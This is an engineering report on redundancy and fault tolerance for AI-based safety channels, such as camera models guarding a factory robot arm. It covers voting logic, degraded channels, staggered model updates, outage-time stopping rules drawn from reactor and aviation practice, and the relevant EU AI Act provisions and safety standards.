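The result shows that the mechanism works against the faults it was built for, at a failure rate far higher than any usable car would have. It also depends on some generous assumptions. The simulated voter and restart mechanism never fail. When choosing a module to restart, the simulation favours compromised ones with a probability of two thirds, but a real system might be unable to identify them, and if it could, it could restart them immediately. A skipped decision leaves the car's speed and steering unchanged, so during a long run of disagreements the car would not respond to the road or traffic.

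Restarts also create outages. If a restart takes half a second and one happens every 3 seconds, one of the three modules is offline about a sixth of the time. A system that restarts its channels this often has to treat operation with a missing channel as normal, and its safety case has to cover that condition.

### A channel that responds but has degraded

A degraded channel is harder to detect than a crashed one because it keeps voting. In simulator tests that Machida (2025) presented at a software workshop, a three-version system stayed safe with one compromised model but not with more. The first degraded channel may therefore cause no visible trouble, but the factory needs to find it before a second one degrades.

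Reactor operators look for such channels by comparing, every 12 hours, the readings of channels that measure the same quantity. A large difference suggests that one has drifted. They also check how often the protection computers have restarted themselves. According to the NRC, a computer that restarts itself three or more times in 12 hours needs a functional test, even if it seems to be working. The factory should likewise log every restart, because restarting can clear a fault's symptoms and hide its cause.

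Comparing channels doesn't work if the same change degrades all of them, as new overalls might. The random checks of recent pictures described earlier can reveal such a change in the workplace. To detect damage to a model, the factory can regularly feed it stored pictures with known answers.

Bypassing a degraded channel can make the vote miss more workers. Suppose one of three channels now misses 24% of workers while the others still miss 1% each. If errors are independent, the 2oo3 vote misses 0.49% of workers. Bypassing the weak channel raises that to 1.99%, because a bypassed channel counts as missing everyone. Treating the channel as tripped instead lowers the miss rate to 0.01%. In the rejuvenation study, removing a compromised module raised reliability from 0.882 to 0.977, but only because the two remaining models could skip a decision when they disagreed. For the factory arm, skipping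 a decision means stopping, so the equivalent is 1oo2 (treating the weak channel as tripped) rather than 2oo2 (bypassing it).

### Updating the models

Models also need planned updates, because the world changes after training. Machida compares retraining constantly on new data with retraining only after performance has fallen too far. In his mathematical model, each policy gives better availability under some conditions. His model has two components in a chain, where one feeds the other, so the results may not apply to parallel channels.

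An update needn't take a channel offline for long. Engineers can train the new model on other computers while the old one keeps voting. They can then run the new model in *shadow mode*, where it receives live pictures and the system records its outputs but doesn't count them as votes. Only the final swap needs a bypass or a stop, and the factory should keep the old model ready in case the new one performs poorly.

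Updating both channels from the same new data can make the system less safe even when each model improves. Suppose each model misses 2% of workers and both miss the same worker 0.4% of the time, so α is 0.2. The factory then retrains both on the same new pictures with the same labels. Each model now misses only 1% of workers, but both miss the same worker 0.6% of the time. Testing each model separately shows that its misses have halved, but a system in which either model can stop the arm now misses 50% more workers.

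The factory should therefore update one channel at a time and measure the new pair's joint misses before updating the other. Staggering the updates gives time to notice a bad one, but it doesn't keep the models different if both end up with the same training data. The channels need at least partly separate new pictures and labels to stay different.

Engineers should also check for workers whom the old model detected and the new one misses. Average performance can improve even while the new model is worse at detecting one group of workers, such as people in wheelchairs.

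### What a channel should pass before it votes again

Reactor practice is also a useful model for testing channels. Technicians bypass one channel at a time, feed it a test signal, and check that it trips within a set tolerance of its limit. For the protection computers, they also verify that the correct constants are installed. Other tests cover the logic and the breakers that cut the power, and the tests overlap so no part of the path goes untested. If a setting has drifted more than expected but is still on the safe side, the NRC requires an evaluation before the instrument returns to service.

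For an AI channel, the equivalent of the constants is the model file, detection threshold and camera calibration. A model with the right weights but an outdated threshold may behave quite differently from the one engineers approved. A hash of each file is enough to check that it matches the approved version.

The next step is to test the model on pictures with known answers. A test with only 20 pictures of workers would have a more than 99% chance of catching a model that misses 24% of workers. But a model whose miss rate had doubled from 1% to 2% would find all 20 workers about two times in three. This short test is enough after a lens cleaning or a restart. A new model needs to be tested on thousands of pictures, including some taken in the difficult conditions, and the test should count the misses it shares with its partner.

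The last test is end to end. Someone disables the other channels' ability to stop the arm, puts a dummy in the danger zone, and checks that this channel stops the arm. Nobody should be near the arm during this test. Technicians then remove the bypass and confirm that it is gone. Miller describes how a stuck contact could keep a channel in bypass after the switch has returned to normal, which a status light would reveal.

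### Compensating for the missing channel

If work has to continue with a channel missing, the simplest way for the factory to reduce the risk is to slow the arm down. By the stopping formula given earlier, an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second and a worker walking towards it cover a combined 1.02 metres before the arm stops. At 0.25 metres per second, they cover 0.27 metres, nearly all of it from the worker walking. A slower arm also hits less hard and is easier to avoid. But if the remaining model never detects the worker, the arm won't stop, whatever its speed.

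Narrowing the task can help more if it excludes the conditions that the missing channel covered, which a general instruction to "take extra care" does not do. For example, a factory that loses its thermal camera should stop working in the dark, where the ordinary camera is weak. If it loses the ordinary camera, it should avoid hot air, where the thermal camera is weak.

A person with a stop button can replace an offline channel for a short time, subject to the limits on human attention described earlier. That person should watch the zone directly rather than check the model's output. A locked gate is better because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything.

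A compensating measure has to reduce risk by as much as losing the channel increases it. If losing one of two independent channels makes misses 100 times as common, letting people enter the zone 90% less often offsets only a tenfold increase. The factory would have to cut entries by 99% to get back to the original risk, which in practice means locking the gate. If the models shared so many errors that losing one makes misses only 2.5 times as common, a 60% cut would be enough, but the original risk was much higher than with independent channels.

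## When should the process halt until every channel is available?

Every hour of running with a channel missing adds some risk. Stopping removes that risk but can create another, for example when workers have to clear half-moved boxes from around the arm. A *stopping rule* is based on weighing these risks in advance, so that nobody has to weigh them during a shift with production waiting. Its main number is the *allowed outage time*, the longest the process may run with a channel missing.

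The decision to halt the process until every channel is available depends on whether the process has a safe state, how risky stopping is, how often the protection has to act, how much weaker the protection is with a channel offline, and how long the repair will take.

### The break-even time

An occasion on which the protection has to act is a *demand*. In a fenced factory cell, a demand might be someone walking into the danger zone while the arm is moving. Let λ be the number of demands per hour, and Δ the amount by which losing the channel raises the probability of missing one. Each hour of running then adds λ × Δ missed demands on average. If S is the risk of stopping and restarting, measured in the same unit, the two risks are equal after

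T = S / (λ × Δ).

Suppose someone enters the cell once in 1,000 hours. Bypassing one of three channels raises the miss probability from 0.0003 to 0.0199, an increase of 0.0196. If stopping and restarting is as risky as 0.0001 missed demands, then

T = 0.0001 / (0.001 × 0.0196) ≈ 5 hours.

If stopping carries no risk, S is zero and so is T, so the arm should halt at once. But the risk depends on how the machine stops. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, warns against cutting the power where that would create a hazard, as when a clamp loses its force and releases a tool. An arm holding a heavy box should therefore put it down before stopping.

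The break-even time varies enormously with the inputs. These examples use the same stopping risk and the same independent channels, each with a 1% miss rate:

| Channel bypassed | Time between demands | Added miss probability | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three (2oo3) | 1,000 hours | 0.0196 | 5 hours |
| One of three (2oo3) | 8 hours | 0.0196 | 2.4 minutes |
| One of two (1oo2) | 1,000 hours | 0.0099 | 10 hours |
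| One of four (2oo4) | 1,000 hours | 0.0003 | 14 days |

If the voter instead counts the missing channel as tripped, misses don't increase, so the formula gives no limit. But this causes more false stops, which matter if stopping is risky.

Shared errors lengthen the break-even time even though they make the system less safe. If the three channels still miss 1% each but α is 0.4, bypassing one adds only 0.0072 to the miss probability, because that channel was contributing less. The break-even time therefore rises from 5 hours to 14. But even with all three channels working, the system misses about 30 times as many people as independent channels would. The formula compares running with stopping but doesn't determine whether the risk of running is acceptable, so a stopping rule needs a separate cap on that risk.

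The decision at the start of the outage also depends on the expected repair time. If the spare part will take two days to arrive, the factory should stop immediately, because running for five hours first would add the risk of running to the risk of stopping. If the repair will take an hour, running until it is finished carries a fifth of the risk of stopping. When nobody can predict the repair time, running until the break-even time and then stopping is a reasonable compromise, since its total risk is never more than twice that of the better choice.

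### When the stopped process is still dangerous

Unlike a stopped robot arm, a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling. If standing still adds its own risk of s per hour, the break-even time becomes

T = S / (λ × Δ − s).

As s approaches λ × Δ, the break-even time grows without limit. Beyond that point, stopping never reduces the risk.

In February 1982, the McGuire Unit 1 reactor lost its high-pressure emergency injection. The plant's rules required a fairly rapid shutdown when certain safety equipment was unavailable. According to NRC's *Issue 59*, regional staff worried afterward that such a rule could put a plant that was otherwise running normally into a "less safe" condition.

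In *Risk-Based Evaluation of Allowed Outage Times (AOTs) Considering Risk of Shutdown*, Mankamo, Kim and Samanta turned this concern into a method. They plot two curves, the accumulated risk of continuing to operate and that of shutting down, for repairs of different lengths. The shutdown curve starts above zero because changing the reactor's state can set off a disturbance, but it usually rises more slowly. The allowed outage time should be near the point where the curves cross. Shutting down is not justified if it would not make the plant safer. *Probabilistic Analysis of Limiting Conditions for Operation Action Requirements* (1995), by the same researchers, adds that when the systems needed for shutdown are degraded, shutting down may be at least as risky as continuing.

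In one case they studied, a boiling-water reactor has two of its service-water trains (parallel sets of cooling pumps and pipes) out of action and a two-day limit. They estimated a 94.9% chance that the crew would repair at least one train in time, a 4.5% chance that the limit would expire first, and a 0.6% chance that a disturbance or forced shutdown would interrupt the repair. They also found that extending the limit beyond about three times the average repair time changes the risk very little, because nearly all repairs have finished by then. That assumes crews don't slow down when they have more time. In their main calculations, they assumed that a crew facing a limit can halve its repair time, partly by cutting paperwork and postponing other jobs. But they note that a very short limit could lead to hasty repairs, an effect they did not include.

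### How US reactor rules set the limit

The NRC's standard rules for reactors combine a condition, a required action and a *completion time*, the time allowed for the action. The rules count equipment as operable only if it and its supporting systems, such as power and cooling, can perform their functions. By that definition, a working factory camera is unavailable if the lights it needs fail.

For the four-channel protection system described earlier, the 2004 text from NRC gives these limits:

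| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One channel inoperable | Bypass it or put it in trip | 1 hour |
| | Repair it | Before the next startup that follows a cold shutdown |
| Two channels inoperable | Bypass one and put the other in trip | 1 hour |
| | Repair one of them | Before the next functional test |
| More than two inoperable | Follow the general shutdown rule | At once |
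| High temperature in a protection computer's cabinet | Test the channel | 12 hours |
| Three automatic restarts of a protection computer in 12 hours | Test the channel | 24 hours |
| Action for one or two inoperable channels, or a test, not completed in time | Bring the reactor to a state where the requirement no longer applies | 6 hours |

One missing channel doesn't force a halt by any fixed date, because the other three still provide two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting. With two missing, the repair can wait three months at most, because most channels have a functional test every 92 days. Operators get six hours to shut down so that they can reduce power in an orderly way without straining the plant.

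The reactor may keep running with a channel missing, but after a cold shutdown it must not be restarted until the channel works. This fits the break-even formula well, because the risk of stopping is a reason to keep running only until the shutdown. By then the plant has already taken most of that risk, and waiting for the repair adds little more. A factory could likewise start a new run only when every channel is working, regardless of what it allows during a run.

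Other reactor limits are shorter when the missing equipment matters more. One US plant's rules allow seven days of operation with one flood-protection channel out and 24 hours with two, according to an NRC document. For the tanks that hold emergency cooling water, operators have 72 hours to correct the boron concentration but only 24 hours to deal with too little water or a closed valve, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*.

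A plant that wants a longer limit can calculate the added risk. In the 2011 edition of NRC's guide, which NRC replaced in 2021, this is the estimated rate of core damage with the equipment out, minus the normal rate, multiplied by the length of the outage. This is the same calculation as λ × Δ × T for the factory. The guide lists 8, 12, 24 and 72 hours and 7 and 14 days as normal limits. Under the guide, a request can't rely on risk figures alone, which makes sense because a small error in a small probability can change the calculated limit from hours to weeks.

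### Minimum equipment lists in aviation

An airliner has thousands of parts, and on many flights at least one of them is out of order. Its *minimum equipment list* sets out which items may be inoperative at departure, how many of each must still work, and what conditions apply. For example, an aircraft with a broken weather radar might be allowed to leave only if no storms are forecast on its route. The manufacturer draws up a master list for the aircraft type, the aviation authority approves it, and each airline writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work.

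Each listed item also has a repair deadline. In the US and European systems, an airline must repair category B items within three days, category C items within ten days and category D items within 120 days, not counting the day the crew found the fault. Each category A item has its own limit. An airline can often get one extension through a procedure the authority has approved.

The list applies before take-off, when the aircraft is already in a safe state. Aviation authorities let the aircraft leave if the remaining equipment and the extra conditions keep the flight acceptably safe. Under the break-even formula, it should stay at the gate, since waiting there costs money but endangers nobody. The authorities' rule caps the risk rather than comparing two risks, and it works only because engineers have assessed each item beforehand. An AI channel would need the same assessment before it could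 go on such a list.

### A week on one channel

A ZVEI white paper applies a similar cap to factory machines. Conventionally, a machine with a two-channel safety function stops as soon as it detects a fault in one channel. The white paper describes how it could instead keep running for up to a week. No standard covered this kind of operation when the paper came out.

The proposal adds a *decision-maker*, a component that judges whether a detected fault is tolerable. It must be at least as reliable as the safety function. If it determines that a random component failure definitely caused the fault, it starts a one-week timer and the machine shows a yellow warning light. The machine goes to its safe state if the timer runs out or a second fault occurs. If the fault is repaired in time, the machine can keep running, but it can't start a second week without a repair. The machine's builder has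 to design all of this and can set a shorter limit, and the user can't add it later.

The argument depends on how hardware fails. A second hardware channel that works today will probably still work next week. If it fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance of such a failure within a week is 0.17%. ZVEI's model calculations show no significant increase in the probability of failure over one or more days. ZVEI still advises against using the much longer periods that the calculations might allow, because whatever broke the first channel may soon break the second.

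None of this applies to a channel that relies on a trained model. An image model that misses 1% of workers misses them from the first minute, however new its computer is. If the factory has two independent models under 1oo2 voting and loses one, and a worker enters the zone every hour, a week on the remaining model would add about 1.7 missed workers. ZVEI also always treats systematic faults and common causes as intolerable. By that rule, the arm should stop if a test shows that one model no longer recognises people in the new overalls.

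The white paper also describes two ways to run for longer. One is to add protective measures, such as barriers or specially trained staff. The operator must then acknowledge the warning promptly, or the machine goes to a safe state. The other is to switch on another safety function, such as limiting the machine to very slow movement.

### A turbine that tripped on one failure

Two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting should let a process continue when one channel fails, but it doesn't guarantee this. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine with three safety controllers (R, S and T) that used this voting. Over about ten minutes, R began to overrun its time slots and fell out of step with the other two. Its signals no longer matched theirs, and its connections to the input and output modules timed out. R then disabled its outputs, as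 its design required after a critical internal fault, and the safety channels went to their safe values. At 21:56:55 the log showed false fire, gas and emergency-button signals all at once, and the turbine tripped.

The author, reliability engineer Nguyen Khac Sau, calls the trip an intended protective action, not a malfunction. By the definition used here, it was also a spurious trip, because nothing was wrong with the turbine. His explanation is that 2oo3 tolerates a fault only while the controllers stay synchronised. That may be right, but two healthy controllers should have outvoted R, and he doesn't explain how R alone could push every channel to its safe value. A shared module that depended on R could be the reason. This is one engineer's account of an unnamed plant, so outsiders can't check it.

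Counting votes assumes that the channels are separate and that each sends only "yes" or "no", but a failing computer can also send late messages, flood a shared network or keep the voter waiting. Before relying on 2oo3 to keep the arm running, the factory should test it by making one channel fail slowly, because switching a channel off cleanly is too easy a test. The turbine's early alarms were also useful. Ten minutes is rarely long enough for a repair, but in that time an automatic rule could take the controller out of the vote or reduce the load before a sudden trip.

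### Processes that can't simply stop

A car that loses a channel on a motorway is in danger whether it keeps driving or stops in its lane. It should try to reach a stable, stopped condition, which engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Some risk remains even when the car is parked on the hard shoulder.

Suppose the car meets one hazard an hour, and losing one of two independent channels adds 0.0099 to the probability of missing it. If stopping in a live lane is as risky as 0.002 missed hazards, driving on for about 12 minutes adds as much risk as stopping. The car should therefore drive to an exit five minutes away but not finish an hour-long trip. If it reaches a wide hard shoulder where stopping is a tenth as risky, the break-even time drops to just over a minute, and it should pull over there. Because the right decision changes along the road, the car needs to keep track of where it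 could stop. These numbers are invented, and real ones would depend on traffic, speed and visibility.

Peng Jun, who heads the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, describes three levels of fallback in 赛博对话's *彭军详解三级冗余应急机制* (2026), a short clip from a video podcast. The main system drives normally. If it has a problem, a chance he puts at one in 10,000, a completely independent second system finds a safe place and pulls over. If that fails too, a chance he puts at one in a million, a third system stops the car in its lane.

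The order is sensible because each level needs less from the car than the one before. The odds are hard to interpret because the clip doesn't specify whether they are per trip, per hour or per kilometre, or whether one in a million is the second system's own failure rate or the rate at which both fail together. If it is the second system's own rate, multiplying it by the first system's rate would again assume that the failures are independent, but a flood or a faulty map could affect all three systems.

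An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away, so much of the stopping rule has to apply before take-off. A twin-engine airliner must normally stay within an hour's flight of a suitable airport at single-engine speed, unless the aviation authority has approved a longer distance for that aircraft and airline. That hour is in effect an allowed outage time for an engine, and the route planner makes sure the aircraft can meet it.

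In medicine, the harm from stopping often grows with time. Suppose a hospital uses two models to find bleeding in brain scans, so that doctors see urgent patients first. One patient an hour has a bleed, and losing a model raises the chance of missing it from 1% to 3%, which adds 0.02 missed bleeds an hour. Switching the service off would make every scan wait its turn. If those delays do as much harm as 0.05 missed bleeds an hour, the service should keep running however long the repair takes. It may be even better to halt part of the service, letting the remaining model move scans up the queue but not using its "clear" results to move any scan down. Patients would keep most of the benefit, and a missed bleed would do less damage because the scan would not be moved down the queue.

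### What a written rule must contain

The EU's AI Act mentions fail-safe plans but gives no time limits, so the rule has to come from the people who design and run the system. For the factory arm, it might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No valid output from a channel for half a second, or a missed dummy in the daily test |
| Immediate action | Put the box down and stop |
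| Time limit | Zero while anyone can enter; until the end of the shift with the gate locked and the zone empty |
| Extension | Once, by a safety manager who isn't responsible for production, in writing, before the limit expires |
| Restart | Channel repaired and tested, bypass removed, zone checked, start button pressed from outside the fence |

The trigger should be something a computer or a scheduled test can detect, because people can disagree about whether a channel "seems unreliable". It also has to catch the fault soon after it occurs. If the factory tests its channels once a month and finds one dead, that channel has been dead for about 15 days on average. A five-hour limit that starts at discovery then covers only a small part of the outage, so testing every day would reduce the risk far more than cutting the limit to four hours.

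The rule should limit the total hours the factory runs with a channel offline per month or year, as well as the hours per outage. Otherwise the factory could run for another five hours each time a channel fails. If a channel of the 2oo3 system fails ten times a year and the factory runs for the full five hours each time, that adds about 0.001 missed demands a year to the normal 0.0026, an increase of more than a third.

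The authority to extend the limit should rest with someone who doesn't lose money when the machine stops. US reactor operators need a licence amendment to change a completion time in their rules. In 2012 the NRC announced an industry scheme for extending these times using each plant's own risk calculations. NRC's *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505* records that the staff later found problems while reviewing individual plants' requests and suspended approval of that version in 2016. Agreeing on when a plant may extend its own deadline was difficult even with professional risk models and a full-time regulator.

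ZVEI requires that a machine stopped by a dangerous failure not restart automatically before someone has repaired the fault. This matters for software because a crashed program often restarts by itself. Without such a rule, the arm could start moving again while a technician is leaning into the zone to find out why it stopped.

### Why temporary bypasses last

Stopping a production line immediately and visibly costs money, while the added risk of running with a channel missing is invisible and almost always does no harm. In the five-hour example, a manager who runs for 50 hours instead adds about one chance in 1,000 of a missed demand. If the manager does this 100 times, there is a 91% chance that the added risk never causes a miss. From this experience, which is almost worthless as evidence, the manager will probably conclude that the limit was too strict.

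There is also a reasonable argument for each extension. Suppose the five hours are over and the technician needs one more. Another hour adds 0.00002 missed demands, while stopping adds 0.0001, so continuing is safer if the estimate is right. An hour later, the technician may need another hour, and the same reasoning applies. But it relies on repair estimates from people who want to avoid a stop, and the first overrun is a good reason to doubt them. Allowing a single extension, as aviation does, lets the factory continue when the estimate is most likely to be right and prevents it from extending the limit indefinitely.

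The bypass should also expire automatically, because if staff have to remove it themselves and forget, the machine keeps running with the bypass in place. A warning an hour before expiry gives them time to finish the current job before the machine stops.

ZVEI argues that limits that are too strict, like spurious trips, give people a reason to tamper with safety equipment, although its white paper offers no figures and its members sell the equipment. NRC accepts that a repair taking longer than the limit can be a reason to request a change. A factory that keeps asking for extensions should first look at why its repairs take so long, because keeping a spare camera in stock may cost less than losing one shift.

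## What do European law and technical standards ask for?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors and faults, but it doesn't require redundant channels. Engineering standards have much more detailed rules on redundancy, but most of those rules were written for hardware and conventional software.

### What Article 15 makes binding

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the text. Technical and organisational measures "shall be taken" for this purpose. The provision also permits the use of redundancy, as robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans.

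The *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can therefore choose how to make it resilient. For the factory arm, it could use two image models, or one model and a laser scanner. An authority could object that the arm isn't resilient enough, but having only one model isn't by itself grounds for objection. A second channel doesn't prove compliance either, since two copies of the same network would both miss the worker in dark overalls.

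Recital 75 explains the purpose of the duty. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own. *Recital 75*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives one example of a technical solution, a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies occur or the system leaves its predetermined boundaries. That mechanism suits only a fail-safe system, such as the robot arm. Neither passage mentions voting, a number of channels or a time limit for running with a channel offline.

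Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, and the provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Both requirements matter when a channel is missing. Suppose the provider declares the 0.03% miss rate of three independent channels under 2oo3 voting. With one channel bypassed, the same system misses 1.99% of workers. A careful provider would declare both figures, but the article doesn't expressly require the second.

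The Act also has two rules on stopping. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must, where appropriate, be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must suspend it if it has reason to think normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The second rule depends on someone recognising the danger, so it can't replace a stopping rule like the one in the previous section.

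### Which systems, and from what date

According to *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), a legal blog's summary of guidance on the Act, an AI system in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and it must also require a third-party conformity assessment. A machine builder should also check how the amended Act treats machinery law before assuming that Article 15 applies.

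Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but EU lawmakers have to take its requirements into account when they write future rules under those laws. Much of the best evidence on redundancy therefore comes from industries that the article doesn't directly regulate.

A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged.

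According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system sold in July 2028 could therefore run for years without having to meet Article 15. A provider that later replaces one of the system's two models will have to consider whether the change is significant. The rule could discourage providers from adding a second channel to an old system, even though that might make it safer.

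### The robustness standard is still missing

"As resilient as possible" doesn't give engineers a number to design to. *Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. A provider that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

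The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced an exceptional measure to save time, which lets a draft skip the final formal vote if it gets a positive result in its public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next edition, so the first edition may contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

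The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, the duty to have a quality management system. A provider that follows EN 18286 completely could still have no presumption that its robot arm is robust.

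The most important standard for Article 15(4) is prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), expects it to become the basis for assessing both. In October 2026, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

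The Omnibus sets fixed dates that don't depend on the standards, so the duties could begin before the robustness standard is ready. Providers would then have to justify their designs without a presumption of conformity.

### What the Spanish guideline advises

AESIA has published a guideline on robustness to help companies prepare in the meantime. It came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements. The current revision is dated 10 December 2025. The guideline isn't legally binding, and AESIA states that it neither replaces nor develops the law. AESIA planned to update it after the Omnibus, so it's worth checking for a newer revision.

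Section 4.3, "Redundancy and backup plans", makes the provider mainly responsible for redundancy. The provider should supply:

- automatic copying of data, models, algorithms and logs
- ways for these components to fail safely
- tools to recover them after a failure
- tools to trace data and reproduce results

AESIA recommends both local and "global" redundancy, ideally with a second device or a secure cloud service. It also recommends keeping systems in different geographical locations, adding capacity as demand rises and tracking versions of the data.

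The worked example is a system that helps police assess whether crime reports are false. Citizens can file a report at any station at any time, so the provider runs the system in several data centres. If one centre fails, the others keep the service going.

This is sensible advice for keeping the system available, but if the model classifies a genuine report as false, an identical model in another city will do the same. Section 4.3 has no advice on running different algorithms in parallel, comparing their outputs or voting. Elsewhere, AESIA suggests considering *ensemble learning*, which combines several models, to make a system more robust. It also mentions voting as one way to resolve differences in which inputs matter most to each model. Neither passage explains how to choose the models or what to do when they disagree.

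The Act's wording may partly explain this emphasis. In AESIA's Spanish original, Article 15(4) refers to *copias de seguridad*, which normally means backup copies of data, while the English version has the broader "backup ... plans". The advice is the same in both languages, so the lack of guidance on parallel algorithms isn't a translation error.

Section 4.3 gives almost as little guidance on maintenance. An organisation that installs the system on its own premises should follow the provider's installation and maintenance instructions exactly. In the police example, an automatic process tests each new version before distributing it. AESIA doesn't specify how to treat a component under maintenance, such as whether to bypass it or count it as a vote to stop.

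The advice on halting is more useful, though most of it is outside section 4.3. According to the introduction, a system must be ready to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when its robustness can't be adequately guaranteed. Section 4.2 describes alerting the people responsible, then shutting the system down automatically if they don't respond within a time "established as safe". Under section 5, the provider should make it possible to notify a human operator, shut the system down, or both when robustness falls below the guaranteed minimum.

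Together these passages give part of a stopping rule, with a trigger, a waiting time and an action. The provider has to choose the waiting time, which may be a fraction of a second for a moving robot arm. AESIA doesn't advise staying halted until every component is available, and it doesn't give conditions for restarting.

Article 15(4) requires providers to deal with *feedback loops*, in which a system that keeps learning may take in its own biased outputs. AESIA also advises applying the same care to models that engineers retrain through updates. The factory in the earlier example has this kind of loop, because it saves on labelling by retraining both models on pictures where they agreed. Under AESIA's reading, it should check the labels of a sample of those pictures before using them.

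### Hardware fault tolerance in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 rates safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the most demanding). It measures redundancy by *hardware fault tolerance* (HFT), the number of dangerous hardware faults a subsystem can have and still perform its safety function. HFT equals the N − M described earlier, so 1oo2 and 2oo3 both have an HFT of 1.

The required HFT depends partly on how many failures are harmless or visible. The *safe failure fraction* is the share of a component's failures that are either safe or detected by diagnostics. For complex components such as microprocessors, one of the two routes in the 2010 edition limits the SIL a designer can claim as follows:

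| Safe failure fraction | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A designer who can detect more failures therefore needs fewer channels. For example, a computer with a safe failure fraction of 95% can support SIL 2 by itself or SIL 3 as one of a redundant pair.

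HFT counts only hardware faults. If the factory runs two copies of one network on two computers with separate cameras, and either can stop the arm, the pair has an HFT of 1. The pair would get the same credit in the table as two very different models, although both copies share every blind spot.

IEC 61508 deals with systematic faults separately. Each component has a *systematic capability* from 1 to 4, which reflects how rigorously its makers avoided design faults. Two components with capability N can together count as N + 1 if a dangerous failure requires a systematic fault in both, and if the designer analyses common-cause failures and shows that the components are sufficiently independent. Adding more components with capability N can't raise the result further.

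That limit seems reasonable after Knight and Leveson's experiment, but the scheme creates a problem for trained models. To claim even capability 1, a developer needs evidence of a disciplined process for turning requirements into code, and nobody writes a network's weights from requirements. Combining two models that have no recognised capability doesn't achieve capability 1 either.

The 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against N-version programming (diverse programs written from the same specification) at SIL 1 to 3, and recommends it, though not highly, at SIL 4. It recommends diverse programs written from *different* specifications at SIL 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4. For the factory, this favours pairing a person detector with a channel that checks for an empty floor over using two person detectors.

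The same table lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a system, although people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in general. It was also written long before modern image models, so it gives very little guidance on them.

### Decomposition in ISO 26262

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which rates safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. (ASIL stands for *automotive safety integrity level*.) *QM* marks a requirement for which ordinary quality management is enough. Under *decomposition*, a designer can assign one strict requirement to two elements with lower ratings:

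| Original rating | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

Each element must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself. The two must also be sufficiently independent, meaning that no single cause, and no failure spreading from one element to the other, could make both violate the requirement. The designer must support this with an analysis of *dependent failures*. Duplicated hardware or software generally doesn't count as sufficiently independent.

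After decomposition, the target for random hardware failures and the work of integrating the two elements still follow the original rating. An ASIL D function split into two B elements therefore still has to meet the hardware target for D.

Suppose a car has an ASIL D requirement to brake for pedestrians, and its designer assigns ASIL B to each of two camera models. Separate chips, cameras and power supplies remove many shared causes of failure. But if the models were trained on the same images, and the second misses 40% of the pedestrians the first misses, the two ASIL B ratings would be hard to justify even with separate hardware.

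The D-and-QM pair suits a learned component better. A learned planner can be rated QM if a conventional checker meets the whole ASIL D requirement by itself. This is the doer and checker arrangement described earlier, and it doesn't require proof that two trained models fail independently. The designer still has to show that a fault in the planner can't disable the checker, and the arrangement is only possible where a conventional program can do the checking.

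### What the newer AI documents add

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), *Functional safety and AI systems*, is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing safety standards. For Class II, they can't fully apply those standards, but they can identify other properties and methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, they can't yet identify such properties and methods.

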